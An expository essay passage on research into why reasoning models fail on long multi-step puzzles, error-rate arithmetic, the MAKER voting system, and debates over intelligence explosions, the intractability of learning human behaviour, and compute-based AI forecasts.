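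As puzzles grew, models used more reasoning tokens at first, then fewer as they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most runs were well below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see this drop as a limit on how reasoning scales, but no theorem about transformers implies it. A longer solution needs a longer chain of reasoning, and a model that writes a shorter chain has probably learned in training to stop early.

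Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt didn't help either. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models failed at carrying out the moves, not at finding the method. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker because the algorithm provided is a search that tries moves and backtracks, which could take many more steps than the 24 moves of the solution.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

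*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argues that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. By Lawsen's count, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens. Thirteen disks need about 82,000, which is more than the models could write. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above 12 from their paper.

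But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, or 4 percent of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models stopped on their own. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early could explain unfinished lists, but not wrong moves. With 10 disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

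The objection about River Crossing was correct, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The original study therefore marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The main result still holds, because models already failed with three pairs. The three-pair puzzle has at most 128 arrangements of people and boat, which a program can check almost instantly, yet Claude made its first illegal move as early as the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger versions, so models may have had little to learn from.

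Other critics blamed random sampling, since a long answer gives a model many chances to draw an unlikely wrong token. Shojaee and colleagues therefore made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate because the most probable token can be wrong.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were usually right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That is a fair point about what the test measures, but it matters less for judging what an agent can do, because the program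 prints 32,767 correct moves whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

Lawsen also raises a problem with Blocks World. The prompt he quotes asks for the fewest moves, but the grader accepted any valid solution. Finding the fewest moves is NP-hard in general, so a model that followed the prompt may have spent its tokens on a harder problem than the one being graded. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal. Shojaee and colleagues don't discuss the difference in their replies to critics.

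### What a constant error rate predicts

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, as long as all earlier moves were correct. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, and so on, which gives:

probability of N correct steps = p^N

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

N = ln 0.5 / ln p

For p close to 1, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p.

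| Correct per step | Length at 50% success | Largest Tower of Hanoi with at least 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 6 disks |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 9 disks |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 12 disks |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete sequences ten times as long, but this adds only about three disks to the largest puzzle it can solve. Plotting results by number of disks therefore hides most of the improvement.

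DeepSeek-R1's results fit the formula fairly well. It solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about one error per 150 moves. At that rate, it should solve 43 percent of seven-disk puzzles and 3 percent of nine-disk puzzles, so a steady error rate roughly accounts for its collapse at nine disks.

Claude's results fit a constant error rate less well. It made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, whereas a constant rate would not change with the number of disks. Its errors were also far more frequent in River Crossing, so p depends on the puzzle as well as the model.

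In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a size that depended on the task, their accuracy often dropped abruptly, in many cases by more than half. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Stronger models have appeared since, and their accuracy probably drops at larger puzzle sizes.

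Utsho and colleagues propose that accuracy should decline gradually if a model follows an algorithm, and abruptly if it matches patterns. This test doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the decline can look abrupt even when the model follows the right algorithm. If such a model made one random error every 200 moves on average, it would solve 73 percent of puzzles with six disks, 53 percent with seven, 28 percent with eight and 8 percent with nine.

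They define the point of collapse as the size where accuracy falls fastest. Under the constant-error formula they also give, accuracy falls fastest at about 1/(1 − p) moves, where p is the chance of getting each move right. Success at that point is about 37 percent whatever the value of p, so the collapse point is just another measure of the error rate. Puzzles whose solutions lengthen slowly would test their hypothesis better.

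### How earlier errors affect later steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that benchmarks of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. A small gain in accuracy per step, from 99 to 99.9 percent, makes the task length at which a model succeeds half the time ten times longer. To study execution separately from planning, they gave models a simple artificial task along with the plan for doing it. A model's error rate rose when its context contained its own earlier errors. The effect was much weaker in models that reasoned before answering.

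*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of steps, using 6,000 trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The three tasks, each 5 to 50 steps long, were tracking seven variables, following changes to a three-by-three grid, and working out alliances and rivalries among ten agents. The table gives the model with the highest fitted p for each task.

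| Task | Model | Fitted p | Length at 50% success | Accuracy at 5 steps | Accuracy at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Claude | 0.987 | 53 steps | 97.5% | 55% |
| Grid | Gemini | 0.930 | 9.6 steps | 65% | 0% |
| Alliances | Claude | 0.863 | 4.7 steps | 35% | 5% |

Chapra and colleagues consider p^N optimistic because an early error corrupts the context for every later step. But when a single error counts as failure, later errors can't make the result worse. For a given average error rate, errors that cluster together make a perfect run more likely. If two steps each fail 10 percent of the time, both succeed 81 percent of the time when the errors are independent and 90 percent of the time when the errors always occur together.

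The grid results also suggest that the formula does not always overestimate accuracy. Claude solved 10 percent of the 50-step problems, compared with the 2.5 percent that its fitted p of 0.929 predicts, but that 10 percent was only four correct answers out of 40.

The effect that Sinha and colleagues found matters more in tasks that allow corrections, because a rising error rate can prevent a recovery that the model would have managed with a clean context. A chain of thought often contains false starts, which stay in the context after the model abandons them and may cause new errors.

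### Steps that differ in size

In the hardest of the three tasks, each step adds an alliance or a rivalry between two agents, and the model must work out which other relationships follow. The five models failed 1,953 of 2,000 trials in total. Claude's success rate was only 35 percent at five steps, the shortest length in the benchmark, so the estimate that it reaches 50 percent at 4.7 steps comes from a fitted curve. The five-step result alone would put that length at about 3.3 steps.

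Chapra and colleagues argue, without claiming proof, that the architecture causes the failure because attention can't keep so many relationships separate. The theory gives this explanation little support. Merrill and Sabharwal's results on finding paths in networks show that a transformer needs few layers to combine the links between ten agents, and a chain of thought can combine them one at a time.

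A step in this task is also much larger than a step in the other two. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one update may affect many of them. If a model got each pair right 99.7 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 45 right about 87 percent of the time, which is close to Claude's fitted value. The low accuracy per step therefore doesn't require a high error rate per pair.

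The models may also have written down too little. When prompted to restate all the agents' beliefs after each of 15 updates, Claude wrote answers averaging about 1,360 tokens, or 91 per update. That is probably too few to list every relationship, and Claude got all 20 problems wrong. A format that labelled each agent's position raised its accuracy to 20 percent. These labels resemble the signpost tokens that Kraus and colleagues recommend for long chains, although four correct answers from one model are weak evidence.

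Accuracy can overstate how well a model reasoned. More than half of Claude's correct answers on the alliance task followed reasoning that contained an error, as did 14.5 percent of correct answers across the whole benchmark. Chapra and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it did not include specialised reasoning models. Such models write much longer chains of reasoning, which might help most on the alliance task.

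### A million moves without an error

A system can complete much longer tasks at the same error rate per answer if it corrects errors as they occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) demonstrates this on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, divides the task into single moves and gives each one to a separate agent. The language model proposes the next move several times, and the system uses the first proposal to collect three votes. The whole run contained no errors.

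Without voting, an even chance of finishing would require an error rate of at most about one in 1.5 million moves. Voting allows a much higher error rate per vote. Suppose each vote is wrong with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. A wrong move then wins only if at least three of five votes are wrong. There are 10 ways to choose three votes from five, so the probability is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million. The chance of no errors over the full run is about 99 percent.

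The total number of model calls for a puzzle of N moves is proportional to N log N. Each additional vote needed to win divides the probability of a wrong move by a roughly constant factor, so the number of votes per move has to grow only with log N. Repeating an unchecked run until one succeeds would take 1/p^N attempts on average, where p is the probability that a move is correct. At one error in 1,000 moves, that is more than 10⁴⁵⁵ attempts for 20 disks. MAKER needed at least three calls per move, or about 3.1 million in total, and few more, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round.

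This calculation assumes that errors are independent. In the actual run, a few moves took notably more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggests that the model repeatedly makes mistakes in certain positions. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the votes share. Meyerson and colleagues reduce the problem by discarding suspect answers, a step they call red-flagging.

Their result shows that language models can take part in a computation with a million dependent steps, so a limit on sequence length does not explain the collapse at eight or nine disks. Dividing the task also avoids a long context. By Lawsen's count, writing the whole solution in one chain would take about 10 million tokens, while an agent that makes one move needs little more than the current position. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries also keep the context short.

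The Tower of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide in this way because it has a known method, each position fits on one line, and there is only one correct next move. In a task such as a software project, nobody can list all the steps in advance. Votes are also much harder to count, because two good answers to the same request rarely match word for word.

### Failures and complexity classes

If theoretical limits caused these failures, models should fail sooner on tasks from harder classes. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this kind of difference with four tasks of up to 500 items: adding numbers, checking brackets, finding the parity of a bit string, and looking up an item by position. In the BAPO model of Tomlinson and colleagues, parity and lookup need no chain of thought, while Laber and colleagues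 conjecture that addition and brackets do.

Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of items on all four tasks. Lookup is the most informative case because this theory classes it as easy at any length. Kraus and colleagues had found that transformers struggle to learn to find an item by its position when inputs are longer than those in training. The decline in lookup therefore looks more like a gap in training than a limit on what the architecture can compute.

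The five models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and all were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On addition, the number of items over which accuracy decays grew from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so adding ten times as many numbers would take about 28 times as many parameters. Larger models didn't reach correct answers in fewer tokens, perhaps because an algorithm takes a certain number of steps regardless of which model runs it.

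These are diminishing returns to size alone, in a single family of older models. The smaller models are built on Qwen and the largest on Llama, so differences between Qwen and Llama may affect the estimate. Better training could change the error rate at the same size.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* introduces ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks based on machines with increasingly powerful memory. In a typical task, the model must simulate a machine and report the number of steps and the final state, and the answer counts as correct only if every part is right. Of 12 models, o3 did best with 27.8 percent, while GPT-5 scored 20.0 percent. The paper reports that accuracy falls as the machines become more powerful, but its results for individual models follow this pattern less regularly.

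| Model | Fixed memory | Stack | Stack with choices | Bounded tape | Unlimited tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

GPT-5 did much better on the most powerful machines than on simple stacks, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the simplest machines. The theory doesn't predict that performance on these tasks will decline steadily as the machines become more powerful. Following a machine for 20 steps takes about 20 short written updates, whatever kind of memory the machine has. The type of machine affects which problems it can solve at every length, but not how hard a short run is to copy.

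Errors in the benchmark may also cause some of the failures. One sample task in the paper gives the machine two different instructions for the same state and symbol, so the stated rules don't determine how many steps it takes. If other tasks have the same fault, a model could follow the rules correctly and still be marked wrong.

Errors in execution, gaps in training and faulty questions together explain these results better than a limit on what transformers can compute. Repeated sampling supports this. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in a single attempt and 39.1 percent at least once in 32 attempts. Each doubling of attempts added about five percentage points, with no sign of a ceiling. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the paper also concludes that the barrier is inefficiency and estimates that reaching 90 percent would take more than 10,000 attempts per task.

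Even then, someone would have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. Choosing the most common of 32 answers raised DeepSeek V3.1's score to only 17.4 percent. Voting works in MAKER because nearly every vote is right, whereas on ChomskyBench the model is usually wrong.

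## Arguments that building human-level AI is itself intractable

Complexity theory also features in arguments about whether human-level AI can be built and how far it could improve itself. In 2014 the science fiction author Ramez Naam argued that each generation of AI would bring a smaller improvement than the one before. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors published what they called a formal proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that no practical amount of computing time is enough once the problem is large.

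### Diminishing returns from one generation to the next

Naam wrote two posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in response to the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that an AI smarter than people would design a still smarter one in less time than it took to create the first. If this kept repeating, the steps would shrink to days and then to fractions of a second. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagreed with Naam but compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, where the answer depends on several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

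Naam's main analogy is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows so fast with their size. Naam writes in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, that even the fastest approximate methods take on the order of N² steps for a system of size N. With a trillion times more computing power, these methods can handle systems a million times larger. If the work instead doubled with every particle added, the same increase would allow only 40 more particles. Naam's argument therefore depends heavily on which kind of problem designing intelligence resembles.

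Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a post arguing that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The calculation assumes that the difficulty of designing an AI is the square of that AI's ability, and that an AI of ability 2 can solve a problem of difficulty 2. Its successor would then have ability √2, or about 1.41, which is 70 percent of 2. But the team, with ability 1, had already solved a problem of difficulty 4 when it built the AI. A better designer should not do worse, and as Gwern points out, the AI could at least copy itself.

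Naam's second post fixed this by assuming that a designer of ability 1 can build an AI of ability 2, where ability means skill at AI research. A designer of ability 1 can then solve difficulty 4, and a designer of ability x can solve difficulty 4x. The successor's ability is the square root of that:

next ability = 2√x

The middle column below follows from this rule and is arithmetic, not measurement.

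| Generation | Ability, fixed hardware | Ability, hardware doubling each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.83 | 4 |
| Third | 3.36 | 8 |
| Fourth | 3.67 | 16 |
| Fifth | 3.83 | 32 |
| Limit | 4 | none |

The series levels off at 4 because an AI of ability 4 can solve a problem of difficulty 16, which is just enough to build another AI of ability 4. Naam's updated post gives the same numbers from the first AI onward, with a gain of 40 percent, then 19 percent, and a doubling overall.

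The limit depends on three assumptions, one of which is the exponent. If difficulty grows as ability to the power p, the series levels off at 2^(p/(p − 1)). That is 2.83 for a cubic problem and 8 for p = 1.5, but 2,048 for p = 1.1. Naam says there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. At p = 1.1 the gains do shrink with every generation, but an AI 2,000 times as good at research as its human designers would still be a major result.

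Naam's chart also assumes fixed hardware, and he says explicitly that it leaves out the new hardware that arrives over time. Suppose that doubling the hardware doubles the difficulty a designer can handle. If hardware doubles every generation, ability does too, as the right-hand column shows. A single hundredfold increase in hardware raises the limit from 4 to 400.

The third is that every generation has the same amount of time. If the AI of ability 4 works for four periods, it can build one of ability 8, which needs eight periods to build one of ability 16. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so ability grows at a constant rate and never reaches a limit. This still supports Naam's main conclusion. On his assumptions, self-improvement proceeds at a constant rate at best with fixed hardware, and only as fast as the hardware grows otherwise.

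Naam's example of Intel fits this version better than the one with a limit. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. The doubling time for performance stayed roughly constant, so progress neither exploded nor levelled off.

In a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, a writer with a background in complexity theory reaches a similar conclusion from a different formula. The writer assumes that the speed of improvement grows with the logarithm of intelligence, so each doubling of intelligence adds the same amount to the speed. Intelligence at time T then grows as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The writer finds such diminishing returns very plausible because they occur in chess, but adds that nobody can know whether designing machines is like chess.

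### Gwern's case against the wider argument

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, reads Naam's posts as one case of a more general argument that complexity theory makes powerful AI impossible. He reconstructs it from these premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the rest.
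4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that any single AI would change little. If the same holds for all AIs together, AI as a whole would change little too. Gwern accepts the logic but considers all five premises questionable or false.

His first reply is that the hardness results mostly concern exact answers in the worst case. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. Satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem, can also be easy in practice. A program took 14.5 seconds to find a plan for one planning problem that, written as a logic formula, had almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. People can also change a problem instead of solving it, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse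 floor so that a robot doesn't need human-level vision.

Some forms of protein folding, one of Naam's examples, are exponentially hard, but Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins from patterns in known ones. Designing an AI may also be feasible in practice, even if some forms of the problem are exponentially hard. In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, a contributor notes that engineers design working computer processors, even though finding one by trying designs at random would take an impossible number of attempts.

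Gwern's second reply is that two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ enormously, because one has faster programs or more hardware. This advantage lets an agent solve much larger problems if the work grows with the square of the number of items, but only slightly larger ones if the work doubles with each added item. The premise that the best agent has only a small lead therefore holds up fairly well for exponentially hard problems without usable shortcuts.

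Gwern then argues that a small lead can be enough. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Chess is very hard to solve exactly, but Komodo only had to play better than Carlsen.

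Brains also show diminishing returns from more neurons. A mouse has 71 million neurons and a cat has 760 million, but a cat doesn't seem ten times as clever as a mouse. Humans have 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat, and Gwern doubts that they are that much more intelligent on an absolute scale. But the difference in intelligence was enough for humans to take over the planet. AI systems could also have an effect through their numbers, because people can copy a program that matches a human expert onto as many computers as they can afford.

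A complexity theorist who debated the essay with Gwern accepted most of these points but objected that some problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, such as predicting chaotic systems and probably breaking well-designed encryption. A superintelligent AI would therefore not be all-powerful, and might be unable to predict how the world would react to its plans. Gwern answered that an agent can often control what it cannot predict, and that spies usually get around encryption by breaking into the devices at either end. This weakens the objection for any particular plan, but the other side can try to keep intruders out of its devices.

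The theorist's other objection, which is closer to Naam's, is that designing intelligent systems might be so hard that an AI would also be bad at it. If people need 50 years to build a human-level AI, that AI might need another 100 to double its own ability, even with much more computing power. Gwern's examples of approximation and large rewards don't rule this out. Complexity theory doesn't establish it either, because nobody has defined the problem of designing an intelligence precisely enough to prove how hard it is.

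### Feedback in AI research

By 2026, AI systems had begun to do part of the research that produces their successors, which gave some evidence on whether this feedback could sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam, who had earlier argued by analogy, uses measurements to estimate that the feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger to do so. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong.

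*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economics writer Noah Smith on Noahpinion, summarises Naam's reasons. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. He also argues that each gain in ability speeds up research less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. He saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

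In a simple model of feedback, each improvement in AI leads to further improvements worth a fraction r of it. The first improvement and all that follow from it are together worth 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r) times the first, if r is below 1. At r = 0.5, feedback doubles the total gain. If r is 1 or more, feedback sustains itself and the total has no limit. If Naam's estimate means that r is between 0.1 and 0.2, feedback adds only 11 to 25 percent.

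Soon afterward, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published evidence that challenges Naam's point about acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of this acceleration. In the simple model, AI would then contribute 0.8 out of a total rate of 2, so r would be about 0.4, well above the range for Naam's estimate but still below 1.

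These figures are uncertain. METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of ability, and Anthropic removed much of the data from the public report. Critics also said that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR had already addressed part of this criticism, saying it could confidently rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause. r may also change over time, since AI could become much better at research or the remaining improvements could become harder to find.

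Naam has also considered whether large numbers of AI agents could make up for weak feedback. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. In the experiments he cites, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits there are fewer such experiments than he would like.

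Weak feedback from self-improvement would not make AI progress slow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes self-improvement that leads to an explosion from self-improvement that only multiplies the speed of progress or soon dies down. It warns that faster progress could be dangerous because safety research might not keep up. Smith thinks that at its present pace AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, with or without an explosion. Naam's argument therefore mainly supports a limit on how suddenly AI could advance, rather than on how far it could get.

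### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij and her co-authors make a stronger claim than Naam in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), which concerns the attempt to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of what people do. Guerzhoy explains their argument and then criticises it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024).

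They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learning method receives examples drawn from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. The method must return a program A of at most a given length. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that are appropriate in situation s, the program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

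Here n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, so the program only has to do better than guessing by a margin ε(n). This margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The method only has to succeed with a probability that meets the same condition.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of them appropriate, and that n is 100 and d is 2. Random guessing is right 1 percent of the time. The program only has to be right 1.01 percent of the time, and the learning method only has to find such a program in one run out of 10,000. This is far from human-like performance, but the low standard makes the theorem stronger, because if reaching 1.01 percent is intractable, so is reaching 99 percent.

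The proof starts from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already knew to be intractable under standard assumptions. The input is a source of examples, each a string of bits x with a single-bit label y. The problem guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts labels noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which is true.

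If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, it could solve this problem as follows:

1. Give the method examples from the source, with x as the situation and y as the one appropriate behaviour.
2. Test the program it returns on new examples. For a margin of one percentage point, about 40,000 examples are enough to tell a real advantage from luck.
3. If the program beats a coin toss, the labels must be predictable, because otherwise no program of that length could do it.
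4. If many repetitions produce no such program, the labels are almost certainly unpredictable.

No fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so none can solve AI-by-Learning either. Van Rooij and her co-authors call this result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition "is intrinsically computationally intractable".

Encryption shows why Perfect-vs-Chance is so hard. A short program can use a secret 128-bit key to give every x a one-bit label. Anyone who has the key can predict all the labels. If the scheme is well designed, the labels look like coin tosses to everyone else, and finding the key by trial and error could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. A learning method that worked on all sources of examples would have to break every such scheme.

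### Arbitrary behaviour and human behaviour

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that D has two different meanings in the proof. It is first the distribution of human behaviour, but the reduction then gives the learning method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any pattern that a computer can generate. A method that learns from human behaviour doesn't have to work on encrypted bits, so its failure on them doesn't prove that it can't learn human behaviour.

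The proof is valid if D can be any distribution, and the paper's appendix requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution". But then AI-by-Learning is just the problem of learning an arbitrary function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are not learnable in this sense.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human-like AI with image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, even though neural networks have been learning to do it since 2012.

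A defender could point out that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit. But this doesn't rescue the conclusion about AI, because people also deal with situations of limited size. If success on a finite collection of photographs is compatible with the theorem, success on a finite range of human behaviour could be too.

Guerzhoy then considers ways to repair the proof. One is to show that human behaviour itself is too hard to learn, but that would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Human behaviour is not arbitrary, since a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have a structure that random pixels lack.

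Another way to argue for intractability would be to find a human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and the results of some algorithms are very hard to predict from examples. But people usually need pen and paper to carry out a long algorithm. If the training data include the written steps, the task may become much easier, for the same reason that a chain of thought helps a transformer. The data may also include program code for the same algorithm.

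The task can become impossible if the data leave out something essential. For example, no method can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key as long as the messages themselves. Guerzhoy doesn't consider this interesting, because failing to guess a stranger's secret doesn't make a system less human-like. Anyone who repairs the proof by assuming such a gap in the data would have to show that the unlearnable part matters to being human-like.

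A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into learning methods. Averaged over all possible problems, no method is better than any other, but a method can be much better on the problems it suits. Convolutional networks, for example, test every part of an image for the same small patterns, which suits them to photographs. No theorem rules out finding equally suitable assumptions for human behaviour as a whole, though perhaps nobody ever will.

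The theorem is also narrower than the conclusion drawn from it, because it covers only learning from examples of what people do. Developers now also train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Even a valid proof about imitation would not cover this training without further argument.

### Impossibility and possible difficulty

Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite claim, that learning can produce human-level AI. His reply doesn't rule out that human behaviour is very hard to learn. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) separates claims that something is very hard from claims that it is impossible.

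Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the obstacle they propose. Producing human-level language might be impossible for any computer, or might take a computer an impractical amount of time. It might be practical for a computer but not learnable from a feasible amount of data. Language models might be unable to represent the necessary computation, or human language might not result from computation at all. For the first two obstacles, he also distinguishes claims that the obstacle exists, which need a proof, from claims that it may exist, which express a conjecture or an intuition.

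The physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorems, which concern statements that a formal system can't prove, to argue that human thought is beyond any ordinary computer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the "frame problem", which includes working out what an action leaves unchanged. The problem is intractable in general, but Fodor didn't claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy counts this as an argument that human-level language may be intractable.

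He classes van Rooij and her co-authors' argument, like many other sceptical arguments, as a claim about learnability. Yann LeCun, for example, holds that human-level language requires an internal model of the world and that language models lack one. Large enough networks can represent such a model in principle, so the dispute is about whether training on text produces one.

Naam's argument concerns AI research rather than language, but it is also a claim about what may be difficult. Its conclusion follows if the difficulty of designing intelligence grows quadratically, which he proposed by analogy. Van Rooij and her co-authors prove an impossibility under standard assumptions, but only for learning arbitrary functions. For human behaviour, the claim that learning may be intractable remains a conjecture.

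Guerzhoy also doubts that producing human-level intelligence is intractable, because physical processes on Earth have already produced it in people. If it were intractable, he argues, either P equals NP or people are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. He considers it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ.

The existence of people shows that a physical process can produce human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show how much computation a developer would need to reproduce it. A problem can be intractable as its size grows and still have solvable cases, and the human brain is one case of a fixed size. Evolution also took billions of years across a whole planet, and it did not work by copying human behaviour. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves that it is possible.

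## Forecasts that rest on the cost of long tasks

Even if nobody can prove that human-level AI is tractable or intractable, someone would have to pay to build and run it, and several forecasters have tried to date powerful AI from how costs and capabilities grow. They estimate how much of something powerful AI requires, such as training computation or the ability to complete tasks of a given length, and compare it with what exists today. The time needed to close the gap is

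years = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(growth per year)

When a task needs a thousand times the available compute, closing the gap takes three years if the supply grows tenfold a year, and ten years if it doubles every year. Computational complexity could delay that date by increasing the compute the task needs or by slowing growth in the supply.

### Cotra's horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made one of the best-known forecasts of this kind in 2020. She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a model with an economic effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her main estimates multiplied three quantities:

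training computation = operations per second of thought × number of training examples × horizon length

The horizon length is how many seconds the model has to think before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. They can tell almost at once when the model predicts the next word, but they might have to wait months if it runs a company.

Cotra considered three ranges of horizon length: up to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), up to a million seconds (12 days) and up to a billion seconds (32 years). The typical horizon in each range is a thousand times longer than in the one before, so training takes a thousand times more computation. She gave the middle range the most weight, and her median date was around 2050.

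This multiplier has mattered less than Cotra assumed. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to about 2040, partly because training with short horizons had come to seem more plausible. Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If every training example had required an hour of thought instead of a second, the total would have been 1.4 × 10²⁹, far more than any known training run. Yet models can now complete many tasks that take people hours. They learn mostly from text, where every token gives immediate feedback, and only part of their training consists of long tasks.

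Cotra now works at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

### From doubling times to dates

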